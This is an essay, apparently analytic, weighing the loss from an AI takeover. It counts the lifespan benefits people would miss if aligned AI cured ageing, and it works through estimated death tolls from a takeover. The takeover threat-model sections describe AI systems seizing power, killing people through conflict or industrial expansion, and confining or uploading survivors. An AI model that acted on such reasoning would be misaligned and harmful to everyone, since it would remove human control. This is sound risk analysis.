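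This problem is more serious for the claim that the fire deprived Ruth of exactly 1,360 years than for the claim that it deprived her of a 97% chance of living past 80 and a fair chance of living for many centuries. McMahan proposed something similar for cases in which the future is not yet settled, weighting each lost good by its probability. The totals in life-years are averages of the same kind, and they don't require a fact about what would have happened to any particular survivor.

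### Harm and failure to benefit

Bradley also raised the best-known objection to the comparative account. Hanna (2016), in *Harm*, discusses a version in which Batman buys a set of golf clubs to give to Robin, who would have been delighted with them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin is now worse off than he would have been, so on the comparative account Batman has harmed him. But surely Batman has only failed to do him a favour. Bradley took such problems so seriously that he recommended removing the notion of harm from moral theory.

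Klocksiem replies that Robin can suffer a harm without Batman having done him harm. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) raise several problems for that reply in *Doing Harm*. Others have looked for a different account. *What it means for an event to harm*, for instance, develops one with a historical baseline, which compares how well off people are with how well off they were before. On a simple version of that idea, the fire doesn't harm Ruth, because she is no worse off on Monday than she was on Saturday. But this makes the arsonist seem as innocent as Batman.

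Batman kept something of his own, whereas the arsonist destroyed something that other people were about to give to Ruth. A takeover could involve both. AI systems that merely declined to design medicines for us would resemble Batman, assuming that they don't owe us their labour. But systems that seize all power also resemble the arsonist, because they stop people from building other AI systems or discovering the medicines themselves. How much they have destroyed again depends on what people could have achieved if the AI had left them alone.

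McMahan uses a case to distinguish the size of a loss from how it feels. Faust and Fred are old men who have had equally good lives. Faust drinks an elixir that makes him eighteen again, and the next day a bus kills them both. The accident is worse for Faust, who had much more ahead of him. Yet McMahan thinks the two men are equally unfortunate overall, because never getting the elixir was a misfortune for Fred too. Faust would just find his misfortune harder to bear. On this view, a takeover after people had started taking Ruth's drug would cause more bitterness than one the week before, but it would not leave them with worse lives.

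The argument doesn't depend on calling a lost benefit a "harm". If the extra years are good, it is worse for Ruth to live to 80 than to 1,440, and a person-affecting view requires only that comparison. Bradley thinks that death is bad because of what it deprives us of, however we define harm. The distinction between harming and failing to benefit matters more in deciding whom to blame, or what one person may do to another.

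Someone might still argue that missed benefits should get less weight than ordinary years of life, even when ranking outcomes. In the worked example where a takeover kills half of humanity, the missed benefits are 68 times the direct death toll. They would still be most of the loss unless each missed year counted for less than 1/68 of an ordinary one. If people had only a 10% chance of receiving the benefits, that threshold would rise to about 1/7. Many people would give missed benefits more weight than that, but giving them less would no longer be an extreme position.

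### Claims and chances

A related objection is that people have no claim to a technology that doesn't exist. Ruth, for example, can't demand that somebody invent a drug for her. Draper's essay gives an example of losing something without having a claim to it. A man's rich aunt, whom he has never met, is gravely ill, and he is likely to inherit her money. Against the odds, she recovers. He is worse off than if she had died, but he has no complaint against her, and he could be disappointed only if he had been hoping for her death.

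The objection has some force in the case of the government that refused to fund the research. It has much less in the case of the arsonist, because having no right to be given something doesn't mean that others may destroy it before it reaches you. Similarly, people who have no right to aligned AI may still have a right that nobody seize control of their world. A takeover and a decision never to build advanced AI both deprive people of the same 11.15 trillion life-years, but the survivors of a takeover also have a complaint about how they lost the benefits.

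Nagel left open how possible a good has to be before missing it is a misfortune. Blindness, for example, is not a misfortune for a mole. Draper raised this problem against Feldman, whose formula implies that each of us suffers an enormous loss every day by failing to find Aladdin's lamp, though it would be silly to be upset about it. Draper proposed that losing a large benefit is a misfortune if one was highly likely to receive it, knew this and hoped for it. Someone who drops a winning lottery ticket down a storm drain has suffered a misfortune, but someone whose ticket doesn't win has not. The chance needn't always be high, however. Draper was inclined to sympathise with a sweepstakes finalist who had a one-in-three chance of a million dollars and lost.

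Ruth already has the winning ticket on the day of the fire, whereas people alive today have only a chance of benefiting. If they have a one-in-three chance of aligned AI that cures ageing, they are in the finalist's position. If the chance is only 1%, Bostrom's minimum from 2003, they are closer to the person with an ordinary lottery ticket. Draper also took seriously the idea that wanting a longer life than is humanly possible is excessive, but noted that advances in biology might change what is possible.

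But Draper was asking when it is fitting to be distressed by a loss, not how much one should do to prevent it. Draper allowed that even failing to find the lamp is worth avoiding if one can. A 1% chance of a million dollars is worth something before the draw, although losing the draw is no tragedy. When deciding what to do, it is enough to multiply the benefit by its probability. Reducing the result again because the benefit was unlikely would count the same fact twice.

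### Whom the different views count

Person-affecting views agree about Ruth, because she exists whatever happens. They disagree about people who are not yet alive.

The narrow view used in the calculations so far counts only people who exist at the time of the decision. Roughly 130 million people are born each year, so if the transition to advanced AI is twenty years away, about 2.6 billion people will be born before it, perhaps a quarter of everyone then alive. They will have as much to lose in a takeover as Ruth, but the view gives their interests no weight until they are born. Oddly, this means we may ignore a future child's interests now while knowing that we'll have to take them fully into account in five years. For the argument about lost benefits, at least, leaving these people out makes the estimates too low.

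Other views count everyone who will exist whatever we do, whom philosophers sometimes call necessary people. On the day of a takeover, these include the 2.6 billion, since a nineteen-year-old exists whether the takeover succeeds or fails. But when a government chooses its AI policy twenty years earlier, its choice soon changes which children are born, so the necessary people are not many more than those already alive or conceived.

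A "wide" person-affecting view can avoid this result. On such a view, if a child will be born whichever policy the government chooses, it is better to have a child with a better life, even if that means a different child is born. This doesn't imply that having a child is better than having none. The 2.6 billion therefore count when the government chooses, and so does the quality of later generations' lives, if there will be later generations either way.

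In a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, H.F. asked why humanity couldn't simply accept a future without advanced AI or life extension. A commenter suggested that person-affecting views may be dominated by the possibility of large future populations of "necessary" people, meaning people who will exist whatever we do. On a strict reading, few of these could be our descendants, and alien civilisations are a better candidate. If some alien civilisations will exist whatever happens on Earth, and AI from Earth could one day help or attack them, their interests might outweigh those of everyone now alive.

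Asymmetric views give weight to preventing miserable future lives but not to creating happy ones. On these views, what has been said about Ruth still holds, but there is another concern, which could easily be larger. If a takeover led to ten billion people at a time living in misery for 10,000 years, that would be 100 trillion life-years of misery, about nine times the benefits that people alive today would have missed. However, a takeover that killed everyone would prevent any later miserable human lives, which counts in its favour on some of these views. McMahan doubted that the asymmetry makes sense. If creating a person could harm but never benefit that person, every decision to have a child would carry a risk for the child with no possible gain, so there would always be a presumption against having children.

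Contractualists don't add up benefits across people. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person's objections to a principle are considered separately. Ruth's complaint is therefore as large as her own loss of 1,360 life-years, not the combined loss of 11.15 trillion, however many other people have the same complaint.

Someone who never exists has no complaint. Scanlon, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick all deny that preventing people from coming into existence would make human extinction wrong, since nobody can have an interest in being brought into existence. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) challenge Finneron-Burns and Frick on this point in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. Finneron-Burns and Frick still think that causing extinction would be wrong, and Finneron-Burns's reasons concern what it would do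 to people alive at the time, such as cutting their lives short. Losing centuries of life fits naturally among these reasons. A child born before a takeover would have the same complaint as Ruth, because the child would already exist.

Refusing to add up benefits doesn't rule out the trade that looked so objectionable in the life-year totals, in which half of humanity dies and everyone else lives another 1,400 years. Each person who would die could object to losing 40 years, but each survivor could object to missing 1,360 if the trade were refused. If only the size of the loss matters, the survivors have the stronger objection and the trade should go ahead. To avoid that conclusion, contractualists have to say that killing people is much harder to justify than failing to benefit them, even when the benefit is far larger. This is plausible, but then a survivor's complaint about centuries lost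 to a takeover can't rest on the number of years alone. The complaint is strongest where the takeover wronged the survivors by taking away something they were about to receive or could have obtained for themselves, as the arsonist did to Ruth.

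## Whether aligned AI would give people alive today much longer and richer lives

Ruth's drug was ready to go on sale when the arsonist burned down the laboratory, but nobody has such a drug today. To provide one, aligned AI would have to speed up biology a great deal and produce treatments for ageing itself rather than for one disease at a time. People alive now would also have to live long enough to use the treatments and be able to get them. Let b be the chance that all of this happens for a given person, assuming that AI is aligned, so b doesn't include the risk of a takeover.

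### How much AI could speed up biology

The best-known optimistic forecast is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. It covers the first five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", his term for systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Millions of copies would work at ten to a hundred times human speed and run experiments by controlling laboratory equipment or directing technicians. Amodei thought such systems could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer.

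Amodei claims that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Many of these came later than they could have. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If such delays were due to a lack of insight, AI could shorten them. Amodei guesses that discoveries would come at least ten times as fast, giving medicine 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He is very sceptical of a century's progress in a single year, because some experiments depend on the results of others, and greater intelligence can't make cells and mice grow faster.

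CRISPR is an example of a good idea that scientists overlooked for a long time, but we can't infer from it how many other ideas they are overlooking, or how many discoveries came late because they required better instruments, such as microscopes. The factor of ten is an informed guess by someone who has worked in both biology and AI and has a commercial interest in AI.

Some readers thought Amodei was too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that Amodei's essay assumes AI will stay only a bit smarter than the best humans for five to ten years, without arguing that progress will stop there. Amodei had accepted in a footnote that powerful AI would probably help build even more powerful AI, but he expected this to matter less than people might imagine because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

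Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years depends on the stronger kind of system. He assumes, without arguing for it in detail, that a superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore the old to full youthful vigour. Amodei predicts a human lifespan of 150, which would leave the median person alive today with nearly 120 more years. If that were also the average, the full loss in the worked example would be about five times the direct death toll, instead of 69 times.

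AI has already changed biological research. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize in 2024. Drugs designed with AI have also reached patients. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested one against a deadly scarring of the lungs. In this phase 2a trial, an early stage at which researchers look for signs that a drug works, 71 patients took either the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. Patients who took 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98 ml of lung capacity, while those on the placebo lost 20 ml. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and covered only one disease.

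Shimabukuro (2026), a mid-year assessment written with help from ChatGPT, judged that the evidence that biology is accelerating was too strong to dismiss as hype, but that clinical evidence did not yet support Amodei's larger predictions, such as the doubled lifespan. That clinical evidence would be missing at this stage even if Amodei is right, because new drugs usually spend years in trials and his forecast only starts once powerful AI exists.

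### Whether medicine can treat ageing itself

The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues made the best-known sceptical case in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024). They studied deaths from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed. According to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, they concluded that at most 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100.

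*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by estimating how long people born in different years live. Among those born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the best-performing countries rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast gains are 37 to 52% smaller. Even if future death rates fall twice as fast as expected, the gain is only 0.32 years per birth year.

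The slowdown makes sense because an adult's yearly risk of death doubles roughly every eight years. A treatment that halved the risk at every age would therefore make a sixty-year-old about as safe as a fifty-two-year-old is now, and would add about eight years to life. Cutting the risk by 90% would add about 27 years. Even Bostrom's modest case, in which people keep ageing and gain only 20 years, would require a cut of more than 80%. Adding a century this way would require cutting the risk about 6,000-fold at every age. To add many centuries, medicine would have to treat ageing itself so that the risk stops doubling.

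Olshansky and colleagues don't deny this. They wrote that radical life extension in countries where people already live long "remains implausible" unless new technologies address ageing itself, as Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reported. Their study, which assumes nothing about AI, describes what medicine achieved over three decades without slowing ageing, so it can't show whether anyone could slow it. An expert on ageing makes this point in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now*, comparing the limit to a glass floor that current medicine can't break but future medicine might. *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century*, from Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for longevity research, similarly argues that past results came from treating the symptoms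 of ageing rather than its causes.

In the 1960s, many forecasters believed that death rates had little further to fall, but progress against heart disease then brought them down substantially. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026) recalls this episode and notes that life expectancy is still rising in parts of Spain, northern Italy and Switzerland. These gains are a reason to expect ordinary medicine to add some more years of life, but they have little bearing on whether people could live for centuries.

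The demographers give us good reason not to expect very long lives by default, but hardly any reason to think that Amodei or Bostrom is wrong about what AI could do. The optimists still need evidence that ageing is treatable, though, and one of Amodei's arguments is weak. He argues that because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, doubling it again to 150 would be "on trend". As he acknowledges, most of the earlier gain came from preventing early deaths, especially of children, so it doesn't show that an adult's body can last twice as long.

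Animals provide better evidence. Silencing a single gene in worms nearly doubled their lifespan, as *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) recounts. Amodei cites drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and turtles that live for 200 years. So the pace of ageing can change, through evolution and in the laboratory. But treatments that work in short-lived animals have tended to do less for longer-lived ones, and nobody has stopped a mammal from ageing. *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections* describes a more pessimistic theory, on which ageing is the result of "random losses in molecular fidelity" rather than a treatable disease. If that is right, doctors would have to repair many kinds of damage repeatedly.

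A treatment that only slowed ageing would do much less for people alive today than one that reversed it. Suppose a drug halves the pace of ageing from the day someone starts taking it, so that the risk of death doubles every 16 years instead of every 8. A 40-year-old with 40 years left to live would then have about 65 years left. A 70-year-old with 16 years left would have only about 22, because the drug can't undo the ageing that has already happened.

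### The first human trial of reprogramming

Researchers have begun to test a possible way to reverse ageing. In April 2026, an ophthalmologist in California injected a treatment called ER-100 into the left eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). Glaucoma damages the nerve that connects the eye to the brain, and existing treatments can slow vision loss but rarely restore sight.

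ER-100 is based on work by the scientist Shinya Yamanaka, who used four genes to return adult cells to an embryo-like state. It uses a modified version of his method, called partial reprogramming, which is meant to make a cell work like a younger one without changing its type. A harmless virus carries the added genes into the eye, and the patient takes a common antibiotic, doxycycline, for eight weeks to switch them on.

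Life Biosciences (2026), which developed ER-100, describes the trial as phase 1, so it mainly tests safety, although it also measures vision. It will include up to 18 people, 12 with glaucoma and six with another disease of the optic nerve. In October the company reported its first results, which Park (2026) describes in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*. Three people had received the treatment, which appeared to be safe, and two of them showed early signs of better vision. DeepTech's *返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026) adds that all three were glaucoma patients on the lowest dose, that the improvements appeared by day 56, and that none had a serious side effect.

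This is very weak evidence that the treatment works. Visual field tests are noisy, and patients often score better with practice, so two improvements among three people could easily be chance. DeepTech notes that researchers don't yet know whether the gains last after patients stop taking doxycycline. Even if the treatment worked completely, it would rejuvenate only some cells in one eye and wouldn't affect how long anyone lives. Doing the same throughout the body would be much riskier, because cells that go too far back can lose their identity and form tumours. The trial matters because doctors have now tried this kind of rejuvenation in a person, and nobody has yet been seriously harmed.

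### What intelligence cannot hurry

The ER-100 trial began in March 2026, and researchers will follow participants for up to five years. Tundra Space, a website that republishes trial registry entries, lists March 2032 as the completion date. Later trials can start before then, but researchers must still wait five years to learn a treatment's five-year effects.

Amodei thinks that trials are slow mostly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. When a treatment works very well, approval can be much faster. Regulators approved the first COVID vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He expects good drugs to take about a year from start to finish, with many trials going on at once.

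A treatment that reversed ageing could plausibly be tested quickly. In rich countries, about 50 in every 1,000 eighty-year-olds die each year. If the treatment gave them the death rate of healthy twenty-year-olds, fewer than one in 1,000 would die. A trial of a few thousand people could detect that difference within months. A drug that only slowed ageing would be much harder to test, because treated and untreated people would start with the same risk of death and their risks would diverge gradually. Testing it on healthy forty-year-olds could take decades.

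To avoid such a wait, researchers need a biological marker of ageing that they can measure within weeks or months. Amodei guesses that this may be the most important part of what is missing. The marker has to track ageing itself, since a drug could improve a blood test without slowing ageing. Researchers can be confident in a marker only once they know that people whose scores improve live longer, and AI can't shorten the years it takes to observe that.

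Even an excellent trial can't show that a treatment will keep working for 500 years. It may not have to. de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, argued that early treatments might need only to keep people alive until better ones arrive. If medicine improves so fast that people's remaining life expectancy rises from year to year, they could live indefinitely even though no single treatment would give them centuries. The biologist David Sinclair had suggested in a radio debate that medicine could achieve only a modest increase in lifespan, say 30%, but de Grey thought that modest success would lead to much more. (Sinclair later co-founded Life Biosciences.)

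Escape velocity makes the problem easier for people who are young now, because the first treatments need only give them a few more decades. But new treatments would then have to keep arriving, including some for forms of ageing that no one has lived long enough to experience. Amodei hopes that a lifespan of 150 would give most people alive today enough time to live as long as they wanted, but says there is "certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible". Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years depends on medicine achieving something like this.

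Someone also has to manufacture the treatment. Treating a whole body this way would take far more of the virus than the tiny injection an eye needs. If factories could produce 500 million courses a year, supplying everyone alive today would take about 16 years. A pill would be much easier to make. Robots might eventually build factories very quickly, but existing factories will have to make the first robots.

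Bostrom doubts that AI just short of human-level general intelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long trials and then take time to reach people worldwide. In his model, however, the death rate falls as soon as an aligned superintelligence arrives. Such a system might need far fewer trials, but assuming it needs no time at all is too generous.

If people kept dying at today's rate of roughly 170,000 a day, around 620 million of the 8.2 billion now alive would die during a ten-year wait, 1.2 billion during twenty years and 1.9 billion during thirty. The figures for the longer waits are probably too low, because today's population will be older by then. These deaths are central to the case against delaying AI, but they are a weaker reason to doubt the size of the lost benefits than the uncertainty about biology, because about three-quarters of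 the people now alive would still be alive to benefit even after thirty years. Most of those who missed out would be people who are already old.

### Who would get the treatments

A farmer in Malawi would get the medicine only if the people aligned AI served wanted her to have it, or if someone could make them share it. Bostrom doesn't discuss in his paper whether either would happen. He notes only that the citizens of the leading country and the people who launched the system might gain more than others.

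At first, the gains would go mainly to the owners of the AI systems, patents and factories, and to the governments that taxed them. Amodei is fairly optimistic that rich countries would share life extension with their own citizens. Markets tend to make valuable technologies cheaper, and voters would demand access to something so important. Governments would also save money on pensions and health care if their citizens stopped growing old.

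This assumes that voters keep their power and that governments still need healthy workers. In the past, states had a practical reason to keep ordinary people alive and well, because they needed them to work and fight. If machines can do both, that reason disappears. People who own no AI would then depend on whatever political power they had kept, or on the owners' goodwill. A little goodwill could be enough, since treating everybody might cost almost nothing in a very rich world. But some people enjoy having power over others, and controlling who grows old would give them a great deal of it.

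Amodei is less confident that AI can end poverty than that it can invent new medicines. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. He points out that vaccination campaigns eliminated smallpox, and that polio and guinea worm are nearly gone. AI could help with the logistics of such campaigns, and some new treatments would be easier to deliver than old ones. For example, a single injection that prevents malaria for life would be much simpler than treating every infection.

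However, infectious diseases may make the problem look easier than it is. A rich country that pays to eliminate smallpox abroad also protects its own citizens, but ageing isn't contagious. Even a shared danger doesn't ensure equal access. By the end of 2021, a year after mass vaccination against COVID began, more than half of the world's people had received at least one dose, but only about one in ten people in low-income countries had. If a treatment for ageing were a single cheap injection, charities might be able to pay for everyone's. A course that people had to repeat every few years for centuries would need functioning clinics and someone willing to keep paying. Some people would also refuse treatment, although Amodei expects most of them to change their minds, as people usually have with other medical advances.

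Poor people could gain a great deal from aligned AI even if no one cured ageing. According to Bostrom, life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest, so existing medicine, clean water and good food could save many years of life. Amodei puts annual GDP per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year. If the population stayed the same, ten years of such growth would raise $2,000 to about $12,400, roughly China's current level. Several East Asian economies have sustained growth of about 10% a year, but 20% would be far above normal, and Amodei says it would not happen by default.

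### The chance of benefiting

The chance b can be broken into parts. Suppose there is a 25% chance that aligned AI will lead to a treatment that stops or reverses ageing within 25 years. At today's death rate, about 80% of the people now alive would survive until then. If the treatment reaches half of the survivors, then

b = 25% × 80% × 50% = 10%

Each percentage is conditional on success at the previous step, because the steps aren't independent. AI that could cure ageing quickly could probably also make the cure cheap.

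If people who don't benefit have the usual 40 years left on average, expected remaining life with aligned AI is

40 + b × (1,400 − 40)

When b is 10%, this is 176 years. The full loss in the worked example then falls from 11.3 trillion life-years to 1.28 trillion, or from 69 times the direct death toll to about 8 times. For any value of b, the full loss is 1 + 68b times the direct death toll.

| Chance of benefiting (b) | Expected years left with aligned AI | Full loss in life-years | Multiple of the direct death toll |
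|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,400 | 11.3 trillion | 69 |
| 50% | 720 | 5.7 trillion | 35 |
| 25% | 380 | 3.0 trillion | 18 |
| 10% | 176 | 1.3 trillion | 7.8 |
| 5% | 108 | 722 billion | 4.4 |
| 1% | 54 | 276 billion | 1.7 |

The missed benefits add more to the loss than the deaths do if b is above about 1.5%. It is hard to be confident that b is lower than that, and just as hard to show that it is higher, because the 25% for biology is little more than a guess. Bostrom's assumptions imply a much higher figure. Someone who thinks ageing consists of thousands of unrelated kinds of damage would choose a much lower one, and no existing data could settle the disagreement.

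Smaller improvements in health add little to the total. If people also have a 50% chance of gaining 25 years from better ordinary medicine, their expected remaining life rises from 176 years to about 189, and the multiplier rises from 7.8 to 8.4. Better ordinary medicine might be the most likely benefit of aligned AI, but nearly all of the expected gain comes from the less likely possibility of living for many centuries.

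An average of 176 years also does not show who benefits. If the uncertainty is only about biology, everyone has the same 10% chance of benefiting, and everyone loses that chance in a takeover. But the average would be the same if a treatment were certain to work and the richest 10% of people were certain to keep it for themselves. Those 820 million people could then lose centuries of life in a takeover. The other 7.4 billion would never have received the treatment, so they would lose none of those years in a takeover that left their daily lives unchanged.

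## What a takeover would leave to the survivors

Those 7.4 billion people would lose nothing from a takeover only if it left their daily lives alone. The worked example likewise assumes that survivors live out their usual 40 years, and it also assumes that half of humanity dies. The actual loss depends on the fraction of people a takeover kills (d in the loss formula) and on how long and how well everyone else lives afterwards (VT).

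### How people would die

Redwood Research reached its guess of one half by estimating deaths from three causes: fighting over power, industrial growth, and AI systems that want to harm people.

AI systems might kill people to win power or to keep it. This is most likely if they are only slightly stronger than their human opponents, because a system sure of winning has less need to kill. Failed takeover attempts could also be deadly, and the more rogue systems there are, the more likely one of them would gain from releasing a pandemic. But human coups usually kill a small fraction of a country's people, and killing can provoke resistance that a quieter plan would avoid. One reader objected that coup leaders spare people because they want someone to rule, and AI systems would not. The reply was that rulers who live off mineral wealth also need very few of their citizens. If industry hasn't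 already killed everyone, Redwood Research expects this fighting to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

Even terrible fighting would probably leave survivors. An article in Scientific American considers an AI that could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. There are too many people, spread too widely, for the explosions to reach them all, and too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

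AI systems in full control might kill people as a by-product of industry, by expanding their factories and power stations until they boiled the oceans or used up the living world for energy and materials. Redwood Research estimates an 85% chance that the systems would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive. If they did, it puts the chance that this wouldn't be enough at about 20%, because the systems might be too impatient to accept any delay, might be racing one another and fall behind if they delayed, or might never act on something that matters so little to them.

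Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a 68% chance that people survive this stage. The estimate rises to about 75% because some systems might care a lot about keeping humans alive (a 30% chance) and others might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Averaged over all takeovers, industry kills about 30% of people.

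Finally, AI systems might deliberately harm people. Training could give a system strange preferences about humans, who appear everywhere in its training data, or a system could harm humans to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them. Redwood Research thinks this is unlikely, estimating an 8% chance that it would cause many deaths and a 4% chance that it would cause extinction.

Together, these causes give roughly a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover. In the other 75% of takeovers, about 35% of people die on average. Across all takeovers, an average of about half of humanity dies (25% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%).

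The expected death toll depends heavily on the 85% chance that AI systems would care about us at least a little. Another reader of the estimate put that chance at no more than 10 to 15%. At 15%, the same multiplication gives people only a 12% chance of surviving industrial growth, and the expected death toll rises to around nine in ten people.

### Nearly everyone or hardly anyone

An average death toll of one half may not describe any likely takeover. One commenter replying to the estimate expected AI to kill either almost everyone or almost no one. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back, so the AI would either lose early or finish them off. Armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths down while they work, but deaths rise sharply once they collapse. The commenter compared this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone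 on board, and few kill around half the passengers, because only a narrow range of impacts kills about that share.

The comparison is suggestive, but society-wide disasters don't always follow this pattern. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population and then subsided.

The commenter gave a 29% chance that AI would kill everyone or leave only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it would kill between 1 and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it would kill fewer than 1%. These figures cover all outcomes of AI development, including those without a takeover. If a takeover happened, the commenter expected about 89% of people to die.

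That 89% seems to leave out takeovers in which hardly anyone dies. If the middle cases kill half of humanity on average, expected deaths are 29% plus 4%, or 33% of humanity. Dividing this by the 37% chance that more than 1% of people die gives 89%. But some of the remaining 63% could also be takeovers. If 29 of those 63 percentage points were, the chance of a takeover would be 66%, and expected deaths given a takeover would be 33 divided by 66, or 50%, the same as Redwood Research's figure. Much of the apparent disagreement may therefore be about which outcomes to call a takeover.

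Earlier guesses also centred on one half. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that the chance of a takeover killing billions was closer to 50% than to 99%. He also put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%, which implies a 50% chance that a takeover would kill most people. Another commenter on the essay gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and a one-in-three chance that it would kill everyone, but later revised both figures down. These people read and answer one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be.

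In the discussion under Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill gave a chance of perhaps 80% or more that the human species would survive past 2100 if AI disempowered humanity. But a species can survive with a few thousand members, and a takeover that spared ten thousand people would kill almost exactly as many of those alive today as one that spared nobody.

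### Why a little concern might be enough

The main reason to hope that people would survive a takeover is that keeping them alive would take so few resources. AI systems that meant to spread through space would lose some resources by waiting, because distant galaxies are receding and some would move out of reach. Redwood Research estimates that sparing humans would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. It derives its figure of under a billionth of the systems' eventual resources from this delay. MacAskill makes a similar point about the solar system alone, estimating that all of present civilisation needs about one part in ten trillion of the resources there.

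Christiano put a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year. People would happily spend far more than that on minor aims such as preserving the environment, helping aliens, or showing respect to gods they don't believe in. If AI systems have many tangled preferences, as people do, it would be surprising if none of those preferences favoured leaving humans alive.

AI systems might keep humans alive for reasons other than kindness. MacAskill mentions nostalgia, scientific curiosity, and promises made to win human allies. AI systems might also expect to meet aliens who would reward them for keeping humans alive, or spare humans in the hope that civilisations they will never meet would treat others well in return (which philosophers call acausal trade). Both of these bargains depend on beings whose existence nobody has confirmed. In the Redwood Research estimate, such bargains tentatively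 account for about 60% of the chance that AI systems would care slightly, and concern for humans themselves accounts for the other 40%.

Soares doubts that a truly indifferent AI would leave us alone. It would take the energy in living things as well as the sun's, because it could have both. It would also have a reason to get rid of people who had just built one superintelligence and could build another. The number of horses fell sharply after cars replaced them, and those that remain are mostly there because some people like having them. AI could keep us for the same reason, but Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about us even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

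A powerful AI with a slight fondness for something like human beings might replace us with versions that suited it better, much as people who like dogs have bred them into pugs. Soares counts such a replacement as killing us. Even in the best case, he expects people to end up as something like zoo animals.

Another objection is that an AI that cares slightly about humans might still give up nothing for them. Someone who slightly likes apples but much prefers peaches buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. A billionth of all reachable galaxies might still be a whole galaxy with a hundred billion stars, and such an AI might prefer to keep it. The argument works only if the AI would set aside a small share of what it has for humans, however rich it becomes. Many people do care about others in this way. Few would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one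 more galaxy, even if they thought the galaxy was worth more.

Systems trained on human writing could have picked up this attitude from it. Hutchinson's post mentions that today's models understand vague human requests much better than people expected ten years ago. But a system can understand what people want without caring whether they get it, and one that has taken over has shown that it doesn't care enough to leave people in charge. Nobody has good evidence about which preferences would survive in such a system, so putting the chance that it has this attitude at either 5% or 95% looks too confident.

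### What kind of life

People who survived a takeover might not get to stay in their homes. An AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive would presumably do it in a way that used few resources. Redwood Research considers the possibility that AIs would boil the oceans and move people into shelters, or scan their brains and run them as uploads, minds that exist only as computer programs. Saving people as uploads might take about a trillionth of the available resources. Storing the scans without ever running them would take even less, but for the people scanned it would be no different from death.

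The estimate of one half already includes some of these outcomes as deaths. Redwood Research counts people as dead if AI uploads them against their will and they would still object after thinking it over, or if it rewires their brains so that they approve of it. VT therefore covers only people who remain recognisably themselves. They might even be content, since MacAskill expects people in general to "feel pretty fine with it" in most cases of disempowerment, though a person can lose a great deal without minding.

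There is good reason to think survivors of this kind could have long lives. Most of what an AI would lose by sparing humans comes from the initial delay, while it gathers people into shelters or avoids wrecking the planet. According to the Redwood Research author's reply to a reader, a patient AI would lose very little by comparison if it gave humanity an entire star after a few decades. If so, an AI that has already accepted the delay to keep people alive could cure ageing and make them rich at almost no further loss.

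Whether the AI would share its medicine with the survivors depends on why it spared them. Promises to human allies might well include medicine, since many people would ask for it. Aliens who traded for our survival would probably want us to live decently as well. But an AI that kept humans for experiments, or out of nostalgia for the world that created it, might prefer them to age and die as they always have. One reader imagined an AI that would give up a little to avoid killing people but would gain far more from using a star than from leaving it to humans. Such an AI would provide whatever people needed to stay alive, and perhaps to be happy, but no more.

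Redwood Research acknowledges that some survivors could suffer fates as bad as death or worse. If so, medicine that kept them alive for 1,400 years would multiply the harm, and VT could be negative.

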